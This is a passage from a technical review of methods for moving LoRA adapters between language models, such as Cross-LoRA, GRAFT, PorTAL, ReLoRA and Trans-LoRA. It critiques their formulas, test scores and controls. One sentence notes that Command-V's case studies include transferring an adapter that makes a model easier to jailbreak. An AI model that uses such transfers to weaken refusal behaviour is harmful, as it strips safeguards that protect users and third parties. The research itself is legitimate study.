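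Projecting both sides of the adapter onto the target's 320 strongest directions could delete most of it. Suppose the matrix is 3,072 wide on both sides and the adapter's directions are unrelated to the target's strongest ones. Projecting one side keeps 320/3,072 of the squared norm, or 10.4%. Projecting both keeps about 1.1%, which is about a tenth of the norm. More would survive if the adapter mainly used the target's strong directions, as LoRA-X adapters should between similar models. There is less reason to expect this of ordinary adapters, which can amplify features that the base model represents only weakly.

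Xia and colleagues argue that the loss is negligible because 320 directions hold over 99% of a weight matrix's squared norm. They derive that figure by assuming how quickly the stretches shrink, and it applies to the base model's weights, not to the adapter. If W stretches (1, 0) by 10 and (0, 1) by 1, the first direction holds 100/101, or 99%, of the squared norm. But a projection that kept only that direction would erase an adapter that works only along (0, 1).

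The printed formula can't be calculated when the source and target models have different widths. Ũ_s has as many rows as the target matrix, while ΔW_s has as many as the source matrix, so their product is undefined. This affects every transfer in the paper, because the four test models all have different widths (3,072, 2,304, 2,048 and 1,536).

The natural correction is to apply P to the adapter itself, which gives

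$$\Delta W_t = U_t \left( U_s^\top\, \Delta W_s\, V_s \right) V_t^\top$$

This formula makes the shapes fit and uses the source model's weights again, but it matches directions by strength, pairing the source's strongest with the target's strongest, and so on down the ranking. For a LoRA-X adapter, the part in brackets is ΔΣ, so the formula is the same shortcut that scored 0.124 on SD Efficient, compared with 0.238 for no adapter.

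All of this follows from the equations in the 2025 paper. The code used in the experiments must have done something else, at least for unequal widths, but we can't tell what without reading it. If it does use the printed projection for matrices of equal shape, that would explain why copying the whole adapter beat Cross-LoRA in the ICML study, since the projection keeps only part of the adapter.

### Cross-LoRA's test scores

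Xia and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest gains came on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions.

| Target | Alone | With transferred adapter | With directly trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.38 | 70.65 | 70.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 71.44 | 75.20 | 73.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.29 | 81.30 | 81.72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.38 | 73.72 | 74.57 |

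The recovered share for Llama is 93%, but both adapters' gains are within 1.3 standard errors of zero. The standard error here is about 1.9 points for the difference between two independent scores. The models answered the same questions, so counting the changed answers would give a more precise test, but the paper doesn't include that count. Gemma's gain of 3.8 points is about two standard errors, but it is weak evidence because it is the only gain of that size among the paper's 16 transfers.

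Most of the other scores barely changed. The 14 transfers other than Llama and Gemma on ARC-Challenge raised the target model's score by an average of 0.15% in relative terms. Four of them matched the score without an adapter to the last printed digit, including one on HellaSwag, which has thousands of questions. An adapter that had carried over a useful skill would probably have changed more answers. Some of the changes are also smaller than one question would produce. The rise from 81.29 to 81.30 equals about a tenth of a question, so the scores may be averages over several runs that the paper doesn't describe.

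The scaling settings may have weakened the adapters further. Xia and colleagues trained the originals at rank 16 with α = 32, which multiplies the update by 2. They list rank 320 and α = 64 for the transferred adapters. If the software applied the usual factor of α/r, it multiplied the update by only 0.2, a tenth of the original factor.

Xia and colleagues report averages that make their method look better than the results in their table do. Their mean relative gain is 0.848% for transferred adapters and 0.976% for directly trained ones, which suggests that transfer keeps 87% of the benefit. The plain means of the 16 results in the table are about 0.67% and 1.32%, which suggests that it keeps 51%.

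Direct training was also a weak baseline. It lowered three of the 16 scores, and its learning rate was one-twentieth of the rate Chen and colleagues used for their general adapters. An adapter that hardly changes the target model can look competitive against such a baseline.

In one useful control, Xia and colleagues resized an adapter's matrices to fit the new widths without any alignment. Moved from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama, the resized adapter scored 68.20% on ARC-Challenge, 2.45 points below Cross-LoRA. On the easier ARC questions, it scored 83.20%, compared with 83.31% for Cross-LoRA. The ARC-Challenge difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so the comparison does not establish that alignment helped. A random adapter of the same norm would have been another informative control.

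Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models with similar attention mechanisms and activation functions, but their results don't fit this conclusion well. They describe Gemma as the mismatched model, yet moving adapters from Gemma to Llama gave an average gain of 2.63%, more than the 1.66% from Qwen2.5 1.5B, which they consider a good match for Llama.

### LoRASuite and the Phi upgrade

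LoRASuite also converts the adapter's weights, but then tunes the result on the target. Its central tool is a transfer matrix. In general, moving an adapter between different widths takes one matrix on each side:

$$B' = T_{out} B \qquad A' = A\, T_{in}$$

T_in converts the target's activations into the source's coordinates before the adapter processes them, and T_out converts the adapter's output into the target's coordinates. According to Xia and colleagues, LoRASuite derives its transfer matrix by comparing the singular directions of the two models and works only within one architecture, for example when moving an adapter from a small model to a larger one in the same family.

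Chen and colleagues tried it on the upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, using the film-tagging task.

| Adapter on Phi-4-mini | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRASuite conversion | 8.9% |
| LoRASuite conversion, then tuning on up to 100 labelled films | 26.2% |
| None | 26.3% |
| General tagging adapter | 43.3% |
| Retrained on the user's tags | 57.2% |

The converted adapter did far more harm than the partial copy described earlier, which had almost no effect. Guessing among 15 tags would score 6.7%, so the model lost nearly all of its ability to do the task with the converted adapter. Tuning only restored the model's original performance. The same tuning gave better results when it started from the general adapter, and even from a fresh adapter.

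This is weak evidence against LoRASuite itself, because the published code doesn't support this pair of models and Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the conversion from the paper's equations. They traced the poor result to unusually large converted updates, so an easy next test would be to reduce the adapter's strength. At zero strength, accuracy must return to 26.3%, so a clearly higher score at any setting would show that the converted adapter still contained something useful.

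### Reordering the units before adding a change

A different approach uses the fact that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. If one layer feeds another through two hidden units, swapping the two rows of the first weight matrix and the two columns of the second leaves the network's output unchanged. Two separately trained models may therefore learn similar units in different positions. *Re-basin* methods look for the reordering that brings one model's weights as close as possible to the other's.

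*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) presents a re-basin method for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The main difficulty is that each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel on separate groups of units. Reordering the units freely would mix the heads and change what the model computes, so the method has two stages.

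It starts by pairing whole heads. For head i of the target and head j of the source, it compares the lists of singular values, Σ, of their weight matrices:

$$d_{ij} = \lVert \Sigma_i - \Sigma_j \rVert$$

Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values, so the method can compare two heads by their singular values before matching the units inside them. It adds up the distances for the query, key and value matrices and chooses the pairing of heads with the lowest total. Within each pair, it then reorders the source head's units to make its weights as similar as possible to the target head's. It also reorders the residual connections around each layer, so that the activations they carry still line up with the layer's output when the model adds the two.

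Finally, it applies the same reordering, π, to the diff vector τ and adds the result to the target's weights θ_B:

$$\theta_B + \alpha\, \pi(\tau)$$

Here α sets the strength of the change. A reordering discards nothing, unlike a projection. It would also solve the two-dimensional example, since swapping the two entries of (1, 0) gives (0, 1). Rinaldi and colleagues moved full diff vectors, but reordering the rows of B and the columns of A does the same for an adapter and leaves its rank and norm unchanged.

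The method was tested on two versions of the image model CLIP with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The scores are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Task | Target alone | Diff vector added unchanged | Diff vector added after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Textures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
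| House numbers | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |

Reordering turned four losses into gains and better preserved the target model's other abilities. On a separate set of images, adding the house-number diff vector lowered the target's score by 16.5 points without reordering and by 0.5 points with it.

The gains are small compared with those from fine-tuning the source model, which scored well above 95% on every task except textures, where it reached 75%. If direct training could bring the target model to the same level, the transfer would have recovered at most 11% of the possible gain for satellite images, 7% for house numbers, 2% for traffic signs and 1% for textures. Reordering the units prevented most of the damage but transferred very little of the skill, so two separately trained models evidently differ in more than the order of their units.

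When Rinaldi and colleagues used ten labelled images per class to tune a separate strength for each layer, the gains grew to between 1.2 and 10.5 points. On house numbers, the same tuning without reordering still left the model 16 points below its original score, so reordering mattered even with some labelled data.

In a smaller test, the reordered diff vectors raised accuracy on four language tasks by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The target model started at just 41% to 55% on these tasks, each of which has two possible answers, because the researchers had attached a classifier trained for the old model.

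### What someone with only the adapter could convert

The methods all need the target's weights, which are public if the target is an open model. They differ in what else they need.

| Method | What it moves | Use of the source's weights |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-X | Adapters trained in its own form | To match layers and to read the compact file |
| ProLoRA | Ordinary adapters | To match layers and split the adapter |
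| Cross-LoRA as printed | Ordinary adapters, equal widths only | None that affects the result |
| Cross-LoRA with the natural correction | Ordinary adapters | To find the source's strongest directions |
| LoRASuite | Ordinary adapters | To compute the transfer matrix |
| Re-basin | Full diff vectors | To find the reordering |

The compact LoRA-X file comes closest to making the strong form of the claim true. It holds 320 numbers for each matrix, which have no meaning until someone combines them with the source model's singular directions. A company could use this format to make an adapter much harder to use without its base model. But if it saved the same adapter as ordinary A and B matrices, the file would contain the source model's strongest singular directions. That would reveal more about a confidential model's weights than an ordinary adapter is likely to.

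Without the source model's weights, the only way to convert an ordinary adapter is to project it onto the target model's directions. This can remove parts of the adapter but can't correct a mismatch between the two models, so there is little reason to prefer it to copying the adapter unchanged.

Someone who suspects that the confidential model is a fine-tune of a public one could convert the adapter using the public model's weights in place of the confidential model's. This could only help with moving the adapter to a third model, and any difference between the confidential model and the public one would carry over into the conversion. If the target is the public model itself, the substitute and the target are the same, so a correct conversion should return the adapter unchanged.

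## Fitting a converter from activations and retraining from the old adapter

Mapping weights between two models requires guessing which of their directions correspond, because the weights don't label them. Running the same text through both models avoids this guesswork, because the paired activations show how one model's coordinates relate to the other's. However, fitting a converter to these pairs requires the source model as well as the adapter file.

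### Ridge regression on paired activations

GRAFT, the method that Dinh and colleagues developed, fits its converter by ridge regression. As before, X_s and X_t hold the source's and target's activations at one layer, with one row per token. The converter T should bring X_tT close to X_s without needing large entries, so it minimises

$$\lVert X_t T - X_s \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert T \rVert_F^2$$

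The first term is the conversion error. The second penalises large entries in T, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the derivative with respect to T is zero:

$$X_t^\top (X_t T - X_s) + \lambda T = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = (X_t^\top X_t + \lambda I)^{-1} X_t^\top X_s$$

On the source model, the adapter's first step computes X_sAᵀ. Replacing X_s with its estimate, X_tT, gives

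$$X_t T A^\top = X_t (A T^\top)^\top$$

The target therefore needs A′ = ATᵀ in place of A, while B stays the same.

In the two-dimensional example, the source represents two concepts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the separately trained model has them the other way round:

$$X_s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad X_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here X_tᵀX_t is the identity. Dinh and colleagues set λ to a thousandth of the average diagonal entry of that product, so λ is 0.001. T is then the swap matrix divided by 1.001, and A = (1, 0) becomes A′ = (0, 0.999). The converted adapter responds to the right concept at 99.9% of its original strength.

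The calibration text has to contain whatever the adapter responds to. If it contained only the second concept, the regression would have a single pair, (1, 0) in the target and (0, 1) in the source, and the penalty would set the rest of T to zero. A′ would then be (0, 0), which erases the adapter. Dinh and colleagues took their calibration text from the training data of the tasks they tested, so this problem probably didn't affect them much.

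Several matrices in a layer receive the same input, so they can share a converter. GRAFT fits three converters per layer, 84 in total, for six of the seven matrices that adapters usually modify. It leaves out the feed-forward output matrix, whose wider input would make T take a lot of storage. The converters depend only on the two base models and the calibration text, so the same 84 work for every adapter made for the source model. Anyone who had them could convert those adapters without running the source model.

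GRAFT starts training on a new task from the converted adapter. It holds T fixed while training A and B, then multiplies T into A to produce an ordinary adapter for the target. Training on the target can also correct B's output directions, which the regression doesn't take into account.

### GRAFT's results on ten text tasks

Dinh and colleagues moved adapters from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a related model that also accepts images. For each task, GRAFT chose the most relevant of 28 public adapters by comparing written descriptions, converted it, and trained it for eight passes over roughly 1,200 to 3,000 labelled examples. The baseline was a fresh adapter trained on the same examples. The scores below are percentage accuracies averaged over four runs.

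| Task | Fresh adapter | Converted adapter | Average gain | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TellMeWhy (can the question be answered?) | 79.0 | 83.6 | +4.60 | +4.6 in every run |
| Emotion | 90.8 | 92.6 | +1.80 | +1.4 to +3.0 |
| Amazon product ratings | 62.8 | 64.5 | +1.70 | −3.0 to +5.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 88.2 | 89.7 | +1.45 | −0.2 to +2.0 |
| DoQA Movies (can the question be answered?) | 75.5 | 76.7 | +1.25 | +0.2 to +2.2 |
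| Sentiment of DVD reviews | 95.4 | 96.4 | +1.05 | +0.6 to +1.4 |
| Amazon food ratings | 72.4 | 73.0 | +0.55 | −0.2 to +1.2 |
| ANLI (logical inference) | 72.9 | 73.2 | +0.25 | −1.6 to +1.8 |
| MNLI (is the relation neutral?) | 93.6 | 93.6 | 0.00 | −0.8 to +0.8 |
| Checking a proposed sentiment for a tweet | 91.2 | 90.3 | −0.95 | −1.2 to −0.2 |

The average gain is 1.17 points, about 2.5 standard errors above zero if we treat the ten tasks as a random sample, so reuse probably helped. TellMeWhy accounts for about 40% of the total gain. Its gain was identical in all four runs, which suggests that the runs repeated nearly the same computation and aren't four independent measurements.

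The two tweet tasks use the same tweets, and retraining for both started from the same old adapter. Starting from that adapter helped when the model had to name a tweet's sentiment and hurt when it had to answer yes or no to a proposed sentiment. Dinh and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how the task is framed, though they note that the fresh adapter had little room for improvement on the yes/no version.

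These results don't show how much the converter contributed, because no run started from the same old adapter without T. The experiments also don't include a score for the converted adapter before retraining, because Dinh and colleagues weren't trying to make adapters work without retraining.

Their image tasks show roughly how much reuse can help when no conversion is needed. The old adapters in those tasks were already trained on Qwen2.5-VL, and starting from them raised accuracy by 2.13 points on average, or 1.19 without the questions about book covers. The text tasks are different, but this suggests that their small gains may be due as much to the limits of reuse as to errors in conversion.

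### Conversion without task data

*Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) uses linear converters, without any retraining, to move a different kind of adapter, one that edits the activations passed between layers, to a model with another architecture. The converters are fitted on a small set of prompts, and the case studies include strengthening a model's refusals of harmful requests and making a model easier to jailbreak. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, *Command-V* records activations at only the last token of each of 100 prompts, which gives 100 activations per layer. A linear fit to these can determine the map along at most 100 of the layer's 4,096 directions. GRAFT used about 65,000 tokens. A small prompt set may be enough for a broad behavior such as refusing, but an adapter that separates many similar cases probably needs more.

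Kari (2025), in *Activation Manifold Projection*, converts ordinary adapters between model families. The method, CAST, puts one trainable matrix on each side of the frozen adapter:

$$\Delta y = P_{out}\, B A\, P_{in}\, x$$

P_in converts the target model's activation x to the source model's coordinates, and P_out converts the adapter's output back to the target's. Both matrices are linear, although Kari calls the mapping nonlinear. Multiplying them into A and B would therefore give an ordinary adapter of the same rank.

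CAST trains the two matrices for 1,000 steps on C4, a collection of general web text. The training is partly distillation, since it pushes the target's output probabilities and final activations towards those of the source model with its adapter attached. It needs both base models but no labelled examples of the task.

Kari describes this training as a one-time cost for each pair of models. That seems doubtful if the training uses only one adapter. A rank-16 adapter reads 16 directions in each matrix, so the training error can only correct P_in along those 16. Another adapter would read other directions, where P_in hasn't been trained. GRAFT's converter avoids this problem because its regression doesn't involve an adapter.

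| Transfer | CAST score as a share of the directly trained adapter's score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 85–95% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B | 80–90% |
| GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium | 90–98% |

These figures are ratios of one score to another, not the share of the adapter's gain that was recovered. Kari does not report the underlying scores or the target's score without an adapter. The lower figures for the competing method, Cross-LoRA, are Kari's estimates from results in similar settings.

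An appendix to Ramp Labs' *PorTAL*, which presents a rival method, shows how misleading such ratios can be. On 14 multiple-choice tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 66.7% alone, 79.5% with directly trained adapters, and 68.5% with adapters carried over from another model. The last score is 86% of the directly trained one, which falls within Kari's range for Mistral. But the carried-over adapters recovered only 14% of the gain from direct training, and Qwen3-8B with no adapter would score 84% by Kari's measure.

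The 14% figure is also the closest result for converting ordinary language-model adapters through activations without retraining. It comes from a competitor's baseline, so a better converter might score higher. Ramp Labs calls this baseline Cross-LoRA, but the baseline aligns activations, whereas the published Cross-LoRA uses weights.

### PorTAL: generating an adapter from a task code

Ramp Labs, the research group of the finance-software company Ramp, published PorTAL on its own website. PorTAL represents each task by a code of 256 numbers rather than converting existing adapters. A network shared by all models turns the code into two thin matrices of a standard width. For each base model, PorTAL learns linear maps that resize these matrices to fit the model's layers.

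Ramp Labs trained the task codes and the shared network on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. To move to a new model, it froze both and fitted only the model-specific parts, using up to 2,000 labelled examples per task. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Target | Alone | PorTAL | Directly trained adapters | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 94% |

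The high recovered shares are weak evidence of how much came from the older models, because the new model also trained on labelled examples. As a control, Ramp Labs trained a whole system of the same kind on Qwen3-8B, with nothing inherited. It scored 78.5%, so the inherited codes and network added only 0.7 points.

The stronger evidence for PorTAL is that it needs less data. On Qwen3-8B it reached about 77% with 500 examples per task, while directly trained adapters needed about 1,000. But PorTAL fits one set of maps to all 14 tasks, using up to 7,000 examples in total, whereas each directly trained adapter uses examples from only its own task. This pooling may explain some of the difference. Repeating the control with small amounts of data would show how much.

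Unlike GRAFT and CAST, PorTAL can run on the new model without the old ones. But it requires the task codes and the shared network, and an ordinary adapter file contains neither.

### ReLoRA: retraining from the old adapter

A simpler approach is to copy the old adapter to the new model and continue training it there. ReLoRA, the method by Xu and colleagues, does this in two steps.

The first step looks for a good starting point by tuning the mixture from the copying tests, in which β sets the strength of the old adapter and α sets the strength of the base model's own change. It tests 20 combinations of α and β on 512 labelled examples, using earlier results to choose each new combination. In the main experiments, the selected β was always between 1.4 and 1.9, which fits the evidence from Nutter and colleagues that copied adapters can be too weak at normal strength. The selected α ranged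 from 0.1 to 0.7. The experiments don't include a search with α fixed at zero, so it's unclear whether adding the base model's change helps.

The second step trains the mixture on the task's full training set, with a penalty for moving away from the starting values A₀ and B₀:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert A - A_0 \rVert_F^2 + \lVert B - B_0 \rVert_F^2\right)$$

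The penalty starts at λ = 0.001 and later drops to 0.0001, which leaves the adapter freer to change. With this schedule, training on MMLU reached its target accuracy in 625 steps, compared with 847 without the penalty.

ReLoRA's headline result is getting an adapter ready up to 8.9 times faster than training a fresh one. On MNLI, a test of logical inference, with an updated Llama 3.1 8B, ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours and a fresh adapter took 71. That target was close to the fresh adapter's final accuracy of 91.6%, where progress is slow and a small difference in accuracy becomes a large difference in time. The timings are also inconsistent. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the entire process for the fresh adapter on the same task and model takes 46.5 hours, which is less than the 71 hours given for reaching 91%.

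The total for all six tasks is a better guide. Fresh adapters took 12,628 minutes, copied adapters with ordinary training took 6,671, and ReLoRA took 5,437, including its search. ReLoRA was 2.3 times as fast as starting afresh. Copying the old adapter without the search or the penalty saved 83% as much time as ReLoRA did.

Final accuracy changed much less. It averaged 88.8% from a fresh start, 89.2% from the copied adapter and 89.9% with ReLoRA.

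### Why the old adapter didn't help in Heirloom

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit after the Qwen3-4B refresh, where starting from the copied adapter lowered the score by 1.0 point with the user's labels and by 5.1 points with distillation. They give no interval for either figure, but similar comparisons in the paper have intervals of about 1.5 points either way. The 1.0-point drop could therefore be noise, but the 5.1-point drop is too large for that.

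| | ReLoRA | Heirloom |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the base model | Simulated with a rank-64 adapter | The developer's own refresh, with a new position encoding |
| Alternative starting point | A fresh adapter, which has no effect | A general tagging adapter trained for the new model |
| Training data | 11,314 to 550,152 examples per task | About 70 to 190 films per user |
| What the old adapter had learned | A public task | Tagging in general and one user's taste |
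| Effect of the copied start on final accuracy | +0.4 points | −1.0 with labels, −5.1 with distillation |

The most important difference is probably what retraining would start from without the old adapter. In Heirloom, that is a general adapter that can already tag films on the new model, so the old adapter can add only the user's taste, which the user's labels also supply. Retraining the Qwen adapters from scratch would test this explanation, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so.

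The amount of data could also matter. Training on several hundred thousand examples can correct most faults in a starting point, so the starting point mainly affects how quickly training goes. With about 100 films, more of the starting point is likely to remain in the finished adapter, including directions that no longer suit the new model.

The copied adapter was 7.1 points ahead of the general one before retraining, but the adapters trained from it ended up behind. A good initial score is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a starting point. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their search, which picks the mixture with the lowest loss before training. For most users, distillation and retraining on labels used the same films, so it is still unclear why distillation suffered so much more.

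### Separating the old adapter from the new data

A high score after retraining reflects the combined effect of the old adapter and the new data, so it doesn't show how much the adapter contributed. In Xu and colleagues' main test, the updated Llama model averaged 29.8% without an adapter. Training on the new data alone raised the average to 88.8%, and starting from the old adapter added another 0.4 points. The corresponding gain was 1.2 points in GRAFT and 0.7 points in PorTAL, where the reused parts were a set of task codes and a shared network.

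These differences may overstate the value of the old weights, because the reused adapters had more training in total. ReLoRA's old adapter had already trained on the same task, so a fairer control would train the fresh adapter for longer. Other people trained GRAFT's old adapters, and the extra data they used may account for some of the gain.

The same differences also understate what the adapter file contains, because the old adapter and the new labels largely teach the same thing, so whichever comes second appears to add little. On the refreshed Qwen model, the copied adapter beat the general one when there was no further training, but gave no advantage once the user's labels were available. For someone who has the file but no training data, the relevant results are those from copying alone.

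For someone with a little data, the most informative measure would be how many labelled examples the old adapter replaces. One could train from the old adapter and from a fresh one on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, then compare how much data each needs to reach the same accuracy. Ramp Labs ran a test of this kind for its task codes. For ordinary adapters, the experiments by Dinh, Xu and Chen and their colleagues compare starting points at only one amount of data per task or user.

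## Retraining on synthetic data labelled by the old model

Unlike copying, converting and retraining, which all start from the old adapter's weights, distillation transfers only the adapter's behaviour. The source model (the *teacher*), with its adapter attached, answers a set of prompts, and a new adapter is trained so that the target model (the *student*) reproduces the answers. Only text or probabilities pass between the two models, so they can have different layers, widths and vocabularies.

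Retraining on synthetic data requires more than the adapter file, because the teacher is the whole source model running with the adapter attached. Someone who has only the file could attach it to a related open model and use that as the teacher, but the student would then also learn any faults introduced by moving the adapter.

Distillation also needs prompts. The original training data would be ideal, but these methods are for cases where some or all of it is gone. They differ mainly in where they get their prompts and which ones they keep.

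### How Trans-LoRA works

Wang and colleagues designed Trans-LoRA for cloud companies replacing an old base model. The method has two stages, and the first takes place while the company still has the customer's data.

1. The company trains the source adapter on the real data, 250 examples per task in the experiments, and keeps five of them. It can remove anything confidential from these five.
2. The source model generates imitation prompts, and the company trains a second adapter, the *discriminator*, to tell the real prompts from the imitations.

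The second stage comes later, when the data is gone and the company wants to change models.

3. The target model reads the five examples and generates more prompts like them.
4. The discriminator rejects the prompts that it classifies as synthetic. This continues until 250 remain.
5. The source model, with its old adapter, answers the remaining prompts.
6. The company trains a new adapter on the target with these prompts and answers.

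The discriminator is itself a language model. It reads a prompt x followed by a question asking whether x comes from the named dataset, and answers yes or no. If t(x) is the combined text and φ the discriminator's trainable weights, training looks for

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\log p_\phi(\text{yes} \mid t(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim M_s}\left[\log p_\phi(\text{no} \mid t(x))\right]$$

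The first term rewards the discriminator for answering "yes" to prompts from the real data, D, and the second for answering "no" to prompts generated by the source model, M_s. The second stage keeps a prompt from the target model if the discriminator gives "yes" a higher probability than "no".

Wang and colleagues filter the prompts because they expect the teacher to answer best on prompts that resemble its own training data. On the four tasks they checked, the filtered prompts were closer to the real ones than the unfiltered prompts were. But the discriminator has to be trained while the original data is still available, so the full method can't be used on an ordinary adapter whose owner didn't train one.

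### What "lossless" means

The main test used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 tasks, mostly reasoning, on which earlier language models did no better than people. The source, Llama 2 7B, scored 43.32% with its adapter. The target, Llama 2 13B, scored 37.85% without an adapter and 43.41% with the new one. Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the last score is at least as high as the other two.

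Distillation may still do worse than training on the real data. None of the paper's tables includes an adapter trained directly on the target model with the original examples, and the appendix contains only prompts and a note about the code, so the share of the possible gain that distillation recovered is unknown. It would be 90% if direct training reached 44%, but 32% if direct training reached 55%.

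The definition is also easy to satisfy when the target is much stronger than the source. On GSM8K, a school maths test, Gemma 7B scored 40.64% without an adapter and Gemma 2B scored 14.94% with one, so any improvement to Gemma 7B would have counted as lossless. On MMLU, every target was already 8 to 18 points ahead of the adapted source, and distillation added only 0.7 to 1.4 points.

The paper also does not explain which BIG-Bench Hard questions it kept for testing. The benchmark has at most 250 questions per task, and the paper gives 250 as the size of the original training sets.

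The results also raise doubts about how much of the skill came from the teacher. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on answers from two teachers, each with its own adapter for the task, and used a discriminator built on Gemma 2B in both cases.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B alone | Gemma 2B as teacher | Its student | Llama 2 7B as teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.75 | 31.84 | 43.61 | 43.32 | 45.41 |
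| MMLU | 60.45 | 42.34 | 61.23 | 45.89 | 61.12 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 37.9 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 27.2 | 48.7 |
| GSM8K | 40.64 | 14.94 | 44.58 | 19.64 | 42.30 |

The students' scores hardly depend on their teachers' scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, Llama scored 11.5 points higher than the other teacher, but its student was only 1.8 points ahead of the other student. On Python programs, Llama scored 13.9 points lower, but its student was only 1.3 points behind. On GSM8K, the teacher with the higher score had the student with the lower score.

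Gemma 2B answered about 85% of the GSM8K questions incorrectly. Most of its answers to the synthetic questions were probably wrong too, unless those questions were much easier, yet training on them raised Gemma 7B's score by 3.9 points. The most likely explanation is that Gemma 7B learned how to set out an answer, which it could learn even from wrong answers. This would matter more for the Gemma models, because the experiments used their pretrained versions, without instruction tuning. An easy check would be to have the source model answer the same prompts without its adapter, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a control.

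### How much the prompts matter

Wang and colleagues did test several sources of prompts, again moving adapters from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B on BIG-Bench Hard.

| Prompts for the teacher | Target's accuracy | Change from target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia text | 37.32 | −0.53 |
| The five real examples only | 39.82 | +1.97 |
| Synthetic prompts, unfiltered | 41.95 | +4.10 |
| Synthetic prompts, filtered | 43.41 | +5.56 |

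Unfiltered prompts gave 74% of the full gain, so the discriminator was useful but not essential. Five examples alone gave 35%, which fits the idea that part of the gain comes from learning the form of the answers. Wikipedia text gave none; the teacher's output contains little about a task unless the prompts call for it.

Synthetic prompts can also look right without making sense. For a task that asks what a pronoun refers to, the target model generated questions with no correct answer among the options. Using 15 real examples instead of five made the questions more realistic and raised performance on that task by 13%. The method, which Wang and colleagues call "nearly data-free", therefore uses different amounts of real data for different tasks.

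Since only the answers pass to the new model, the two adapters can be of different types. Wang and colleagues distilled a low-rank adapter on Gemma 2B into a prompt-tuning adapter on Gemma 7B. Prompt tuning learns a few artificial input vectors instead of changing weights. The new adapter scored 43.99% on BIG-Bench Hard. Converting a prompt-tuning adapter into a low-rank one gave 38.14%, slightly above the target model's 37.75% without an adapter.

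Repeated transfers did not visibly lower the score. An adapter transferred from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B and then to Gemma 7B scored 45.04%, compared with 44.12% for a direct transfer with the same discriminator.

### Keeping the prompts on which the adapter made a difference

Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues (2026), in *TuneShift-KD*, replace the discriminator with a test that doesn't require the original dataset. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a piece of text. For an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x,

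$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

The perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 1.5 if it gives every token a probability of two thirds.

The source model answers each prompt once with its adapter and once without. The adapted model then computes the perplexity of both answers. A prompt survives if

$$\text{PPL}(y_{\text{with}}) < 1.5 \le \text{PPL}(y_{\text{without}})$$

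Suppose the adapted model's perplexity is 1.2 on its own answer and 1.9 on the other. The model is confident in its own answer and assigns the other a low probability, so the method keeps the prompt. It would discard a prompt with perplexities of 1.2 and 1.3, because the adapter made little difference, and one with 1.8 and 2.5, because the adapted model is unsure of its own answer.

Guan and colleagues describe the surviving prompts as ones on which the unadapted model has low confidence. The formula doesn't measure that, because the adapted model computes both perplexities. A prompt would also survive if the unadapted model were confident in a different answer. The formula is arguably the better test for finding what the adapter changed.

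Like Trans-LoRA, Guan and colleagues' method starts from five real examples. GPT-4o generates similar prompts from them, and the prompts kept from each round serve as examples for the next. The method discards GPT-4o's answers, so all the training answers come from the source model.

Guan and colleagues compared TuneShift-KD with Trans-LoRA's published scores on three benchmarks and two pairs of models. In all six cases, TuneShift-KD's gain over the target model alone was larger, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. This is only weak evidence for the new filter, because TuneShift-KD also used a different prompt generator, GPT-4o. Guan and colleagues found that prompts generated in Trans-LoRA's way were too repetitive, so the greater variety of GPT-4o's prompts might explain the difference. Their main tables also don't include results for an adapter trained directly on the target model with the real data.

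Their comparison of filters is more informative. The scores are percentages.

| Test and target | Target alone | No filter | Adapter changed little | Adapted model unsure | TuneShift-KD filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 7B | 40.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 44.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 27.9 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 30.1 |
| MBPP, Gemma 7B | 37.8 | 35.8 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 51.2 |
| MBPP, Llama 2 13B | 36.9 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 30.2 | 40.2 |

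Without a filter, distillation lowered the score in all four cases. The teachers were weak, so the unfiltered data probably contained many wrong answers, and copying them could only make a student worse if it was already better than its teacher. Removing the teacher's low-confidence answers would have removed many of these mistakes.

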